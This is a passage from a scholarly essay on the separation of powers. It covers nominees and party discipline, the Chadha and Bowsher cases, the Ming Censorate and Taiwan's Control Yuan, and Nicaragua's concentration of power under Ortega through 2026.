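An official can have some of these marks without others. James's judges could be punished individually and could form their own opinions, but they lacked secure tenure, so most of them were useless as a restraint on him.

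### Nominees, relatives and parties

An incompatibility rule requires only that different people hold the two offices. Someone who wants to control both can therefore comply by finding a second person who lacks one or more of the marks.

The crudest way to evade these rules is to use a nominee, who holds a post in name while someone else takes the profit and makes the decisions. The *Act of Settlement (1700)* barred people born abroad from receiving Crown land either directly or through others "in Trust" for them. Ireland's Place Act of 1793, according to the Ulster Historical Foundation, prohibited anyone from holding a new office worth £200 a year in trust for a member of parliament, and included an oath against "masked employments". The *House of Commons (Speaker) Act, 1832*, in the Irish Statute Book, likewise barred the Speaker from holding a Crown office through anyone acting "in trust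 for him or for his benefit". Such rules depend on tracing who receives the money, so they are less effective against a nominee who keeps the salary but follows someone else's orders.

Relatives are harder to deal with, because a husband or wife has a mind and a career of their own but usually shares a household income and a political future. Opponents of the American clause argued at the Constitutional Convention that members would get posts for their friends and families instead. Many members did later have relatives in office. Elizabeth Dole, for example, was Ronald Reagan's Secretary of Transportation while her husband Robert sat in the Senate. Some couples went further than the law required. Colleen Nunn, the wife of Senator Sam Nunn, left the Central Intelligence Agency and turned down other posts to avoid a conflict of interest.

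Calabresi and Larsen list dozens of such appointments, but they call their evidence anecdotal and stress that the people listed were not necessarily unqualified. A ban on relatives would also exclude people who would have acted independently, and judging by that list, most of them would probably have been women. Disclosure and a duty to stand aside from particular decisions seem better suited to the problem than an incompatibility rule.

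Party discipline can weaken a legislator's independence even when all four marks are formally present. A legislator from the president's party has her own seat, forms her own opinions and answers for her own crimes. But if the party's leaders decide who may stand for re-election, they control her tenure. Her interests are also tied to the president's, as Levinson and Pildes argued. She may then vote against her own judgment.

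France offers the clearest evidence, because article 23 stayed the same while party control changed. When the president's party held the Assembly, he could choose a prime minister he liked and dominate the government. When it lost the Assembly, as in 1986, power moved to the prime minister. Ministers gave up their seats in both periods, so the separation of persons cannot explain the shift in power.

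Rules against holding two offices cannot forbid officials to agree with one another, and few people would want them to, since the parties that encourage agreement also let voters know what they are choosing. The separation of persons depends on whether officials can disagree openly without risking their careers. It still largely works when party members can defy their party and still win their seats. But if one ruler decides every official's career, that ruler can get the same answer from all of them even when a different person holds each office.

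## INS v. Chadha: sorting government acts into three kinds

Enforcing a ban on holding two offices takes only a list of offices, but keeping each branch to its own function also requires a way to tell which function an act belongs to, and lawyers have never agreed on one. The best-known American dispute about this is *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a Supreme Court case that began when a student overstayed his visa. The justices had to classify a single vote of the House of Representatives, and they gave three different answers in three of their opinions.

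### Six names on a resolution

Jagdish Chadha, an East Indian born in Kenya, came to the United States in 1966 on a student visa, which expired in June 1972. In 1973 the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), then part of the Justice Department, began proceedings to deport him. He admitted overstaying and asked for relief under a statute that let the Attorney General suspend a deportation. An applicant had to have lived in the country for at least seven years, be of good moral character, and face "extreme hardship" if deported. An immigration judge, who acted for the Attorney General, not the courts, heard evidence, found that Chadha met all the conditions, and suspended the deportation on 25 June 1974.

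The statute required the Attorney General to report every suspension to Congress. Either House could then cancel it by passing a resolution before the end of its next session, a device known as a legislative veto. In Chadha's case the deadline was 19 December 1975. A week earlier, Representative Eilberg, who chaired the subcommittee on immigration, introduced a resolution against six people, including Chadha. The House passed it on 16 December without a debate or a recorded vote, and before the text was printed. Eilberg told members that the committee had reviewed 340 cases and that these six people did not meet the statute's requirements, particularly on hardship.

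Members may not have known that they were overruling the Attorney General. A year earlier, a colleague had asked Eilberg whether a similar resolution went against the Attorney General's decision. Eilberg said that it did not, although such a resolution could do nothing else.

The resolution went to neither the Senate nor the president. The immigration judge reopened the case and ordered Chadha deported, saying he had no authority to rule on the constitutional question. The Board of Immigration Appeals said the same. Chadha then went to a federal court of appeals, where the INS, the agency that was supposed to deport him, took his side. The court ruled for him in 1980, and the Supreme Court affirmed on 23 June 1983.

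### One vote, three classifications

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six justices. The Constitution says that a law must pass both Houses and go to the president, so the House had broken that rule only if its vote was lawmaking. Burger looked at the vote's purpose and effect and found that it had altered the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. Chadha could have stayed in the country without the vote, but the vote required the Attorney General to deport him. Burger added that if the statute had not included the veto, Congress could have forced this result only by passing a law, if it could have done so at all.

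Justice Lewis Powell agreed that the vote was invalid but thought it was a judicial act. The House had decided that six named people failed to meet existing criteria, rather than making a general rule. It had overruled the official who applied those criteria, much as an appeal court would, but without giving Chadha a lawyer or a hearing. Powell thought the effect was the same in principle as if a court had acquitted Chadha of a crime and the House had then found him guilty. He cited the constitutional ban on bills of attainder as a sign that the framers feared legislatures judging individuals.

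Justice Byron White dissented. In his view, the Attorney General could only propose that a deportable person stay, and the proposal became final only if neither House objected. Chadha's status could therefore change only if the Attorney General, the House and the Senate all agreed. The House did not agree, so he remained deportable under existing law.

| Opinion | What the vote was | Reason | Result |
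|---|---|---|---|
| Burger, for the majority | Lawmaking | It changed the rights of people outside Congress | Invalid, because it bypassed the Senate and the president |
| Powell | Judging | It applied existing criteria to named people | Invalid, because Congress may not act as a court |
| White | A check on delegated power | It refused consent to a change in Chadha's status | Valid |

The choice of label mattered because Congress had put legislative vetoes into nearly 200 statutes over fifty years, on subjects from arms sales to energy prices, often in exchange for giving presidents broad powers. Powell's reasoning would have invalidated only vetoes that decide the cases of particular people, while Burger's, as White complained, invalidated them all.

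### Generality, form and effect

The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings argued in *The Law and the Constitution* (1933) that the three functions do not differ in kind. The American legal scholar Elizabeth Magill makes a narrower claim in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law*, that there is "no principled way to distinguish between the relevant powers" in the contested cases that reach a court. Lawyers have usually tried to classify acts by their generality, form or effect, and the House vote poses a problem for each test.

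Powell relied on generality, quoting Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1810 that legislatures prescribe general rules and other departments apply them to individuals. A vote on six names does not fit that description of lawmaking. But Congress had long settled the cases of individual immigrants through private bills, which passed both Houses and went to the president like any other statute, and Powell accepted that Congress could still admit people this way. If a special act letting Chadha stay would have been legislation, then naming him cannot by itself have made the vote judicial. Powell answered that granting a benefit does not carry the danger of oppression that taking away a right does. This distinction is sensible, but it concerns the risk to the person, not the kind of act. Generality also does not distinguish judging from executing, since the immigration judge and an appeal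 court both decide one person's case at a time.

The vote was neither a statute nor a judgment in form, because the House had passed no bill and held no hearing. But if form settled the question, Congress could avoid the president's veto by retitling a document. Madison warned of this at the Constitutional Convention, and the delegates extended the veto to any "Order, Resolution, or Vote" that needs the agreement of both Houses. Pennsylvania's assembly had shown them the danger by passing measures as "resolves" to avoid the printing and delay that bills required.

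Burger accordingly refused to rely on form, but he began by presuming that each branch uses its own kind of power when it acts, which classifies an act by who performs it. Powell thought this presumption was useful only as a starting point. If it were the whole test, no legislature could ever usurp the work of a court, because everything it did would count as legislating.

The test of effect is too broad. A court that awards damages alters the rights of people outside the legislature, and so does an agency that issues a rule. White pointed out that agency decisions would be lawmaking under Burger's definition, though nobody expects them to pass both Houses. Burger replied that an agency must stay within its statute and that courts can enforce that limit. White answered that the veto was also limited by its statute. He also noted, as Burger acknowledged, that no court had ever reviewed a decision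 to suspend a deportation, because nobody involved had both a reason and a right to appeal.

Whether the vote had any effect depends on the starting point. Chadha's suspension had stood for a year and a half and would have become permanent if Congress had done nothing, which supports Burger. But the suspension had only deferred his deportation, which supports White. Burger's starting point seems closer to Chadha's actual position, since he would have stayed in the country without the vote. Even so, the vote's effect does not make it legislative, because an appeal court that reversed the suspension would have changed his position just as much.

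Burger also called the vote a policy decision, but that does not clearly distinguish lawmaking from applying law. Eilberg had defended the same vote as an application of the statute's conditions. "Extreme hardship" has no fixed meaning, so anyone who applies the phrase to a new case also decides a little of what it covers. In 1979 the INS proposed a list of factors to guide its discretion under other parts of the immigration statute, but it dropped the proposal two years later because it thought nobody could foresee all the factors that might matter.

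### The Comptroller General's arithmetic

Three years after Chadha won, the justices faced a similar question about federal spending. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set ceilings for the federal deficit that fell to zero by 1991. If the expected deficit exceeded the ceiling by more than a set margin, automatic cuts would follow, half of them from defence. The president's budget office and Congress's budget office would each estimate the deficit and calculate the cuts to each programme. The Comptroller General, who heads the federal audit office, would review their figures and report his own conclusions to the president, who then had to order exactly those cuts.

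The president appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, but only Congress could remove him, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for causes such as neglect of duty. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), seven Supreme Court justices found his role in the cuts unconstitutional, for two incompatible reasons. Burger, writing for five of them, held that the work was executive because the Comptroller General had to interpret the statute and judge the facts to carry it out, and that Congress could not give such work to an officer it could remove. The Act's defenders had called the task mechanical, which is hard to reconcile with his freedom to depart from both budget offices' figures.

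Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, denied that the case depended on whether the power was executive. He noted that there was no evidence that Congress had ever removed a Comptroller General, or threatened to, over policy. He relied instead on the Comptroller General's legal duties, which made him an agent of Congress, and on the fact that he would be making policy to bind the nation, which Congress may do only by passing a law. Stevens therefore thought Congress had legislated through its agent, whereas Burger thought it had interfered in the execution of a statute.

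The Act's fallback provision gave a reason to doubt that the work belonged to either kind by nature. Congress had expected a challenge, so it provided that if the courts struck down the Comptroller General's role, the two budget offices would send their figures to a joint committee of Congress. Both Houses would then vote on the figures without amendments, and the president could sign the result, which would make nearly the same calculation part of a statute.

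### Doing without the classification

Some scholars conclude that courts should stop classifying government acts by kind. Merrill (1992), in *The Constitutional Principle of Separation of Powers*, would leave the definition of the three functions to Congress. He would require only that every federal office answer to one of the three branches and obey the constitutional rules for that branch. On his view, the House is part of Congress, so it must act together with the Senate and the president, whether its vote on Chadha was legislative, judicial or something else. The same requirement applies to agents of Congress, so the Comptroller General cannot act alone either. *Structural Indeterminacy and the Separation of Powers* finds a related view among some of the founders, who distinguished the branches by the procedures they had to follow and denied that words such as "executive" conferred further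 powers.

Merrill's rule is easier to apply than any of the tests, and Stevens's reasoning comes close to it. But Merrill's rule protects procedure, not the individual. If both Houses and the president had agreed on a statute deporting Chadha by name, the rule would have allowed it, and only a specific clause such as the ban on attainders might have stood in the way. Burger left open whether such a statute would be constitutional. Powell's test is weak, but his opinion better explains why Chadha had a grievance, since the House took away, without hearing him, what an official had granted after hearing him.

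*Separation of Structures*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, proposes that courts also consider how an institution is built, for instance whether one person runs it or several deliberate together. A court would then give weight to the fact that House members voted on a text they had not seen, though this would not settle what kind of act the vote was.

### What remains of the three functions

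Magill's argument is strongest against judges who expect definitions to settle hard cases. It is a much weaker reason to abandon the distinction, because many acts are easy to classify. Congress made a rule when it required seven years' residence of every applicant. The immigration judge applied that rule when he weighed the evidence about Chadha's life, and an officer who put Chadha on a plane would have been enforcing the result. These cases remain clear even if others fall somewhere between two kinds. This reply is limited, though, because people seldom go to court over the clear cases.

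Vile treats the three functions as a vocabulary for describing what governments do, and the vocabulary is still useful when an act fits two of its words. In these terms, the House both applied a rule about hardship and made a small new one. This describes the vote more fully than any one of the three labels, but a judge couldn't use it to decide which branch should have acted.

As Waldron argued, only the separation of functions depends on sorting powers into kinds, so doubts about classification mainly affect that ideal. These doubts rule out a strict version, in which every act belongs to exactly one branch, but not a looser one that requires a general rule, a hearing and enforcement as distinct steps. Chadha's case can be judged by the looser standard without deciding whether the House's vote was legislative, executive or judicial.

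Checks and balances depend less on sorting acts into kinds. White could defend the legislative veto as a check without settling whether suspending a deportation was executive work. The label still matters when a constitution attaches a procedure to it, and because of Burger's label, Congress lost a check it had used for half a century. But Magill argues that nobody knows how to measure the balance between branches, and that a branch is not a single actor with one set of interests. In practice, a committee and a chairman decided to veto Chadha's suspension, and the other members of the House accepted the chairman's word.

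The difficulty of defining the three functions hardly affects the separation of persons, since one can check whether a senator is also a judge without defining judging. It can still be hard to say which branch an official belongs to. Burger placed the Comptroller General with Congress mainly because Congress could remove him, while Stevens looked chiefly at whom his duties served. Magill concludes that power in the United States is in fact widely dispersed among officials with different incentives, though not neatly divided into three, so the failure of the definitions matters less to anyone who mainly wants power dispersed.

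## The Censorate in imperial China

Imperial China had a separate office, the Censorate, that watched other officials and reported their misconduct to the emperor. This work doesn't fit well under lawmaking, judging or executing, the three categories the justices argued over in *Chadha*. The office dates from the Qin dynasty (221–207 BC) and lasted, with changes, until the empire ended in 1912. English writers call its members censors, after the Roman magistrates who policed public morals, but they had little to do with banning books.

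Censors had two traditional duties, surveillance and remonstrance, which Guy (2021) treats as opposites in *Heard on the Wind*. Surveillance meant finding officials who had done wrong and impeaching them, which in this system meant only accusing them. Remonstrance meant telling the emperor what he ought to do, including when he was at fault. For centuries different people did the two jobs. In a passage translated in Taiwan Today, the Song dynasty writer Hong Mai explained that censors investigated corruption while other officials were there "to warn, to admonish, and to remonstrate with the Throne". By the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) the same officials did both.

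### The Ming offices

In 1380 Zhu Yuanzhang, the first Ming emperor, accused his senior chief councillor of plotting against him and had the man executed. According to *The Ming Dynasty* (Hucker, 1978), he then abolished the council's secretariat, split the military command into five and removed the heads of the Censorate. Of the three, he restored only the Censorate. In 1382 he grouped its investigating censors into twelve circuits named after the provinces, and in 1383 he gave them new chiefs. But the chiefs only managed the staff, and each investigating censor answered directly to the emperor on surveillance.

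Zhu had made himself the only person who coordinated the ministries, the armies and the censors. In one ten-day period late in his reign, he received 1,660 documents on 3,391 matters. He could not check for himself what his ministers told him, so he needed reports that did not pass through them.

| Official | Rank, from 1a (highest) to 9b | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Censor-in-chief | 2a | Manage the Censorate's staff; impeach officials |
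| Investigating censor | 7a | Impeach any official; tour the provinces; criticise policy |
| Supervising secretary | 7a or 7b | Check the papers of one ministry; return faulty edicts |

An investigating censor held the same rank as a county magistrate, yet he could impeach a minister. Emperors usually appointed fairly young men who had passed the civil service examinations to the post because, according to Guy, people feared that officials would come to love their positions more than their principles as they rose. Nobody spent a whole career as a censor, and men moved between the Censorate and other offices.

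Every year an investigating censor went to each province as its regional inspector. If he heard that a county magistrate had sold grain meant for famine relief, he could check the accounts, visit the jail and question the clerks. He could settle minor matters on the spot, but he would report the magistrate to the throne in a memorial, a formal letter that the provincial authorities had no right to stop. He left after a year, so he had little time to make friends in the province.

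Supervising secretaries worked in the capital in six offices, one for each ministry, and were not part of the Censorate. An edict went to them before it reached the ministry that would carry it out. If they thought it mistaken, they could send it back to the emperor with their reasons. This power was weaker than the American president's veto because the emperor could simply insist.

The Ming only partly separated censorial posts from the rest of the administration. After 1453 the grand coordinators, who were in effect provincial governors, regularly held nominal posts as vice or assistant censors-in-chief, "so as to facilitate their affairs", as Hucker quotes. The titles gave prestige to some of the most powerful men in the provinces.

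### Criticism as loyalty

Confucian writers justified remonstrance as a form of loyalty. They held that Heaven had entrusted the ruler with the care of the people and could withdraw its trust, so a minister who kept quiet while the emperor went wrong was helping him lose the throne. When a disciple asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius told him not to deceive the ruler but to oppose him to his face. According to the *Classic of Filial Piety*, an emperor with seven ministers willing to argue with him would keep his empire even if he had lost the Way, the right path of conduct. According to the same book, a son should also argue with a father who is about to do wrong.

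Guy describes the system as aiming at a rule of virtue more than a rule of law. He quotes Hucker's fuller study of the Censorate, which concludes that censors spoke as "guardians of the Confucian governmental heritage" rather than for the will of the emperor or the majority. They held the emperor to a standard he had accepted when he took the throne, and claimed no power of their own against him.

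Madison expected officials to resist encroachment because they wanted to be important. Under the Chinese system, the men chosen instead did not yet have much to lose, and they were expected to be brave. The system depended on the virtue of the critic and also of the ruler, who had to be willing to listen. Criticism also had value apart from its results, since a minister who spoke up in vain had still done his duty.

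### Hai Rui and the Jiajing emperor

The Jiajing emperor came to the throne in 1521. In 1524 he wanted to give his late father the honours of an emperor. Officials who thought this breached the proper line of succession knelt outside a palace gate and wailed in protest. He had more than a hundred of them beaten, and more than a dozen died.

Four decades later the Jiajing emperor had stopped holding regular audiences and was trying to become immortal through Daoist rites. In the winter of 1565–66 Hai Rui, a secretary in the Ministry of Revenue, sent him a memorial accusing him of neglecting the government, wasting money on temples and believing swindlers. Hai was not a censor, but any official could remonstrate. He wrote that the empire had long thought the emperor was in the wrong, and that people were punning on the reign name, Jiajing, to mean "every house is bare".

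By the traditional account, the emperor threw the memorial to the floor and ordered his attendants to seize Hai before he could run away. A eunuch replied that Hai would not run, since he had already bought his coffin and said goodbye to his family. The emperor picked up the memorial and reread it several times. He imprisoned Hai, and judicial officials recommended death, but the emperor never confirmed the sentence.

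The emperor died on 23 January 1567. Xu Jie, his senior grand secretary (one of the advisers who drafted imperial decisions), wrote a final edict in the dead emperor's name that ended the Daoist rites and restored officials who had been punished for their criticism. Hai went free, returned to office and ended his career as a censor-in-chief in Nanjing, the second capital. His memorial had not changed the emperor's behaviour. The critics got what they wanted after the emperor's death, through a successor and a minister who shared their doctrine.

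### The attack on Wei Zhongxian

Wei Zhongxian, a eunuch, ran the palace of the young Tianqi emperor and the Eastern Depot, a secret police force under eunuch control. In the summer of 1624 Yang Lian, a vice censor-in-chief, impeached him for twenty-four crimes, including issuing orders in the emperor's name and having his opponents killed. Dozens of officials sent memorials in support.

The accusation had to reach the emperor through the people it accused, and by the traditional account one of Wei's allies read the memorial aloud to him and left out the worst passages. The emperor reprimanded Yang. An official in the Ministry of Works who had joined the attack on Wei died after a beating, and by the end of the year Wei had driven Yang and his leading allies from office. In 1625 Wei's men arrested them on a false charge of taking bribes from a disgraced general. Yang, the censor Zuo Guangdou,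 the supervising secretary Wei Dazhong and three others died in custody that year, most of them after torture.

Some censors had taken the side of the eunuch Wei. Cui Chengxiu, an investigating censor whose chief had accused him of corruption, turned to Wei for protection and helped him draw up lists of enemies. The independence that allowed Yang to accuse Wei without asking a superior also let Wei's supporters accuse Yang. Guy writes that the accusations and counter-accusations of these years paralysed the court and contributed to the dynasty's fall.

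The Tianqi emperor died in 1627, and his successor was willing to read the new memorials against Wei. He sent Wei away from court, Wei hanged himself, and the emperor restored Yang's honours. The charges were much the same as in 1624 and the offices had not changed, so the different outcome was mainly due to the change of emperor.

### What gave criticism its force

An emperor could leave a critic's memorial unanswered, dismiss him or have him beaten. American presidents also use dismissal to control officials, but it was mild compared with a beating. Remonstrance was still some check on emperors, because punishing a critic had drawbacks that most of them took into account.

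Precedent was one of them. Hucker reports that later generations treated the founder's decisions as a kind of constitution for the dynasty, and the founder had rebuilt the Censorate himself, so an emperor who closed it would have had to overrule his ancestor. The emperor also knew that scholars would one day read both the memorial and his answer, because official diarists wrote down what he said at court and historians compiled an account of his reign after his death. Officials often gained in reputation from being punished. Hai became famous for honesty, and a beating at court could make an obscure official admired across the empire. Guy notes that people thought it bad form for an emperor to dismiss a censor, though emperors did so.

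All of this depended on a doctrine the emperor and his officials had learned from the same books. During a drought in the early summer of 1687, the Kangxi emperor of the Qing, the Manchu dynasty that followed the Ming, feared that his government was out of harmony with Heaven and asked officials to tell him what was wrong. Dong Han, a minor official at the imperial observatory, urged him to open the channels for criticism. The grand secretary Mingzhu, the chief figure at court, replied that they had never been closed. The emperor was not convinced, and in 1688 he signalled that he would accept impeachments based on hearsay. The censor Guo Xiu then impeached Mingzhu, who lost his post.

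That episode can be read as a success for the Censorate, but Guy argues that the emperor already suspected Mingzhu and steered the censors towards targets that suited him. Surveillance worked better than remonstrance because a ruler has good reasons to want his ministers watched. Hucker thinks the censors' powers made the Ming administration largely self-regulating, but that this self-regulation broke down over abusive eunuchs and wayward emperors. In both situations, the person who had to act on a complaint had caused it or depended on whoever had.

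### The three ideals under one emperor

The Ming gave surveillance of officials its own institution, the Censorate, and so separated that function more firmly than most Western governments have, but they did not separate the legislative, executive and judicial functions that Montesquieu named. A county magistrate collected taxes, kept order and tried cases, and the emperor, like Hobbes's sovereign, held all the powers of government.

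The Qing split an impeachment into stages. The censor accused but could not investigate. The emperor decided how serious the charge was and appointed a committee, often of three people, to find the facts. A ministry then recommended a penalty from a written manual. This somewhat resembles what Waldron calls articulated governance, and Guy thinks the procedure gave the accused some protection. But the committee and the ministry only advised the emperor, who decided the case.

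Separation of persons was real below the throne. A censor had three of the four marks of a distinct office-holder. He had his own judgment, since he reported without a superior's approval, and some interests of his own, since boldness could make his name. He was also personally liable for what he wrote. He lacked the fourth mark, secure tenure, and this weakened the other three. Checks were also stronger below the throne. A censor could start proceedings that ended a minister's career, but against the emperor he had only argument and the threat of a bad reputation.

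### Sun Yat-sen's fifth power

Sun Yat-sen, the revolutionary who became the first provisional president of the Republic of China in 1912, wanted to keep the Censorate's work and free it from the emperor. In a speech in Tokyo in 1906, he proposed a constitution of five powers, adding an examination branch to select officials and a supervisory branch to the legislature, executive and judiciary. He argued that Western legislatures could use their power to investigate and impeach as a way to bully the executive, so that power should belong to an independent body. He conceded that the old censors had been no more than the monarch's servants.

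The Nationalist government set up this branch in 1931 as the Control Yuan. The constitution of 1947 kept it, and it still exists in Taiwan. It audits public spending and can investigate and impeach officials, whom a separate court disciplines. Under the 1947 constitution, provincial and city councils at first elected its members. Since the 1990s the president has nominated them for six-year terms, and since 2000 the legislature has had to consent. The president cannot dismiss them at will, so they have the tenure that Ming censors lacked. But a president and legislature that cannot agree on nominees can leave the whole branch empty.

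This has happened twice. After the opposition blocked President Chen Shui-bian's nominees, the Control Yuan had no members from early 2005 until 2008. 聯合報's *賴清德若要步陳水扁後塵，阿扁也會說不智*, an editorial hostile to the current president, Lai Ching-te, reports that more than 30,000 cases piled up and that the next members took two years to clear them, by which time many were out of date. The second vacancy began when the last members' terms ended on 31 July 2026. The opposition parties voted down all of Lai's nominees on 29 September, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees* (2026).

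The nominees for president and vice-president of the Control Yuan each received 50 votes for and 60 against, short of the 57 needed, according to *監院續空…27監委人選 藍白聯手全封殺*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The leader of the Nationalist legislators said that the Control Yuan ignored the ruling party's misconduct, pursued only the opposition and had become the Eastern Depot, the police force Wei Zhongxian once ran. One of his colleagues thought a former prosecutor on the list was qualified, but put his party's decision first and spoiled his ballot.

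Staff can still receive and register complaints, but without members the Control Yuan cannot open investigations, as 聯合新聞網's *監院空窗 別讓制度改革空轉* explains. The same commentary notes that Taiwan's constitutional court suggested years ago that a law could provide for such gaps, but the legislature has never passed one. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a civic group, credits past investigations with exposing failures by officials and courts, including in death-penalty cases. It does not think the Control Yuan has worked well, and it agrees that the legislature should reject unfit nominees, but it objects that the opposition gave no specific evidence against each nominee (張, 2026, *國民黨、民眾黨全面封殺監察院人事案！司改會：誰來回應人民冤屈*).

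Several parties now want to abolish the branch, though the high threshold for amending the constitution makes that difficult. 聯合新聞網's *立院修憲公聽會探討廢監院 學者促審計與調查權回歸國會* describes a legislative hearing at which the scholar Chi Chun-chen argued for keeping the branch and blamed its failings on the people in it. He suggested that if Taiwan did abolish it, the legislature could choose an independent ombudsman to investigate officials and then decide itself whether to impeach them. The power to impeach would then return to the kind of body Sun had wanted to take it from.

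## Nicaragua: separate branches under one ruler

Nicaragua's constitution declared the branches of government independent from 1987 until 2025, although Daniel Ortega controlled all of them for the last part of that period. In Ming China, by contrast, nobody claimed that the censors were independent of the emperor.

Ortega led the Sandinista National Liberation Front, which overthrew the Somoza family's dictatorship in 1979, and he was president when the constitution took effect. Article 129, as printed in La Gaceta's *Constitución Política* (1987), declares the legislative, executive, judicial and electoral powers "independent of each other". The electoral power was a council that ran elections. The president already had strong influence over the other branches. He drew up the shortlists from which the National Assembly chose Supreme Court magistrates and members of the electoral council,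 picked the Court's head, and could issue some decrees with the force of law.

The separation still held in 1990, when the electoral council announced that Ortega had lost the presidency to Violeta Chamorro and he handed over power. Five years later the Assembly amended article 147 so that no president could serve two terms in a row, or more than two in all.

### From a pact to a majority

Ortega stayed in the Assembly, where the constitution gave defeated presidential candidates a seat, and kept control of his party. In 1999 he made a pact with President Arnoldo Alemán, a Liberal, that made it possible to win the presidency with 35 per cent of the vote, according to El Universal's *Nicaragua aprueba reforma constitucional de Ortega* (2026). The two leaders also enlarged the Supreme Court and the electoral council and divided the posts between their parties. Such quotas can work as a check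 while the parties remain rivals of similar strength. But the Liberals split, and Ortega won the 2006 election with 38 per cent.

As a sitting president who had already served from 1985 to 1990, Ortega fell under both limits in article 147. He lacked the 57 Assembly votes needed to amend it, so in October 2009 he and 109 Sandinista mayors went to the Supreme Court. The Sandinista magistrates ruled for him within hours, according to The Tico Times' *In Nicaragua Sandinista Magistrates Accused of Coup Against Constitution* (2009). They reasoned that the ban treated presidents, vice-presidents, mayors and deputy mayors unequally because it applied only to them.

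The Tico Times' *High Court Green Lights Reelection* (2009) reports the obvious objection that Ortega had no right to run again that could be violated, because the constitution itself forbade it. Courts in Honduras and Bolivia later accepted arguments like Ortega's for their own presidents, so the reasoning alone does not prove that he controlled the Court. The speed of the ruling and the magistrates' party affiliation are better evidence of his control.

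Many senior officials, including magistrates, were then reaching the end of their terms, and no party alone had enough votes in the Assembly to replace them. In January 2010 Ortega decreed that they would stay until the Assembly chose successors. The decree weakened judges' protection, because a magistrate whose term has expired can lose his post as soon as the ruling party finds the votes, which makes him less secure than a colleague in mid-term.

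Ortega won again in 2011, in an election that European Union observers criticised for its lack of transparency, and his party took more than 60 of the Assembly's 92 seats. That was enough to amend the constitution, and in 2014 the Assembly removed the limit on re-election that the Court had set aside five years earlier. The same reform gave the constitution its most explicit statement of separation, adding to article 7 that the four powers had "specialised and separate" functions, at a time when one party held every branch.

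Ortega's allies used the courts and the electoral council against the people who could still resist. In 2016 the Supreme Court awarded the leadership of the main opposition party to a rival faction, and the electoral council then removed 28 opposition deputies and alternates who would not accept it. Before the 2021 election the government jailed seven people who hoped to run for president (Infobae, *La Internacional Socialista condena a Ortega y Murillo*, 2026).

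On 9 February 2023 the government flew 222 political prisoners to the United States, and a court revoked their civil and political rights. Hours later, according to the exiled Nicaraguan news outlet Confidencial, 89 of the Assembly's 91 deputies voted to amend the constitution so that "traitors to the homeland" would lose their nationality. An amendment needs a second vote in the following year's session. That vote came in 2024, but the government had treated the amendment as law since 2023.

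Each branch did its own kind of work that day. The executive expelled the prisoners, a court passed judgment and the legislature made a general rule, but the rule came last. In the sequence that Waldron calls articulated governance, the rule comes first so that people can adjust to it before anyone accuses them.

### From powers to organs

The Assembly approved a far larger reform on 30 January 2025 (Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua, *Ley de Reforma Parcial a la Constitución Política*, 2025). It amended 148 of the constitution's 198 articles, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). Ortega's wife and vice-president, Rosario Murillo, became co-president, and the Assembly explained the shared office as a guarantee of women's equal participation, according to International IDEA's *Nicaragua* (2025).

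Under the 1987 constitution, the four powers coordinated with one another. Under article 120 of the new constitution (La Gaceta, *Texto Íntegro de La Constitución Política de La República de Nicaragua*, 2025), the presidency "coordinates" the legislative, judicial, electoral and supervisory organs. In Q Costa Rica's *What is the scope of the constitutional reforms in Nicaragua*, former legislator Eliseo Núñez calls the change of name from "powers" to "organs" the essence of the reform.

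Other clauses turned the regime's existing practices into constitutional rules. Officials whom the Assembly elects stay in office after their terms expire, until someone replaces them. A deputy who changes party loses the seat. Any official who fails to defend the constitution's "fundamental principles" can lose office immediately. The presidency appoints the council that runs judges' careers, yet article 146 still makes judges independent and answerable only to the constitution and the law.

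On 19 July 2026 Ortega declared that Nicaragua would have no more elections. In August the organs of the state publicly endorsed a new constitutional reform, according to Diario Co Latino's *Órganos del Estado respaldaron reforma constitucional en Nicaragua* (2026), and on 1 September the Assembly passed it in the first of two votes. The reform would lengthen presidential terms from six to seven years and bar "traitors" from elected office. Accounts differ on how much of the electoral system would survive. Infobae describes the reform as an end to elections, while a report by the news agency EFE in 14ymedio's *Nicaragua reforma su Constitución para blindar el poder de Ortega y Murillo* (2026) says the next election would move from 2027 to 2028. On 22 October the deputies also voted to replace vice-presidents with "presidential designates" appointed by the presidency, according to Infobae's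 *Ortega y Murillo reforman la Constitución y borran la figura del vicepresidente* (2026). Both changes need a second vote, and the one on the September reform is due on 18 January 2027.

| Date | Functions on paper | Persons on paper | Checks on paper | What emptied them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Four independent powers, though the president could issue some decrees with the force of law | Different people in each power | Presidential veto, which a majority of all deputies could override; Court review of laws | Presidential shortlists, though Ortega still lost power in 1990 |
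| 2010 | Unchanged | Unchanged | As in 1987, with a limit on re-election | Party control of the Court; magistrates serving on expired terms |
| 2014 | "Specialised and separate" | Unchanged | No limit on re-election | A Sandinista majority large enough to amend the constitution; later, removal of deputies and prosecution of candidates |
| 2025 | Each organ keeps its own work, but the presidency coordinates them all | Still different people | Two-thirds of the Assembly can lift a co-president's immunity | Removal of officials for breaching "principles"; presidential control of judges' careers |

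The separation of persons survived best, since Ortega did not need to sit on the Court or in the Assembly while he was president. But the people who sat there had little independence. They depended on the party for their tenure and prospects, and after 2018, when the government met mass protests with lethal force, open dissent could mean prison or exile. Rafael Solís, a friend of the ruling couple and one of the magistrates behind the 2009 ruling, could act on his own judgment only by leaving. He fled to Costa Rica in January 2019 and wrote in his resignation letter that the couple had made the branches of the state disappear.

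The checks failed because the bodies that had to consent no longer had opposed interests, a condition under which Persson, Roland and Tabellini's model predicts that checks fail. An Assembly that votes 89 to 2 for the president's amendment might never use its veto, however strong that veto is.

### Façades and how to score them

Vile remarked that constitutional theory has to deal with "façade" constitutions, and Nicaragua shows why. On paper, Nicaragua in 2014 was closer to his pure doctrine than Britain, where ministers sit in the legislature. Anyone who ranked the two by their constitutions alone would have put them in the wrong order.

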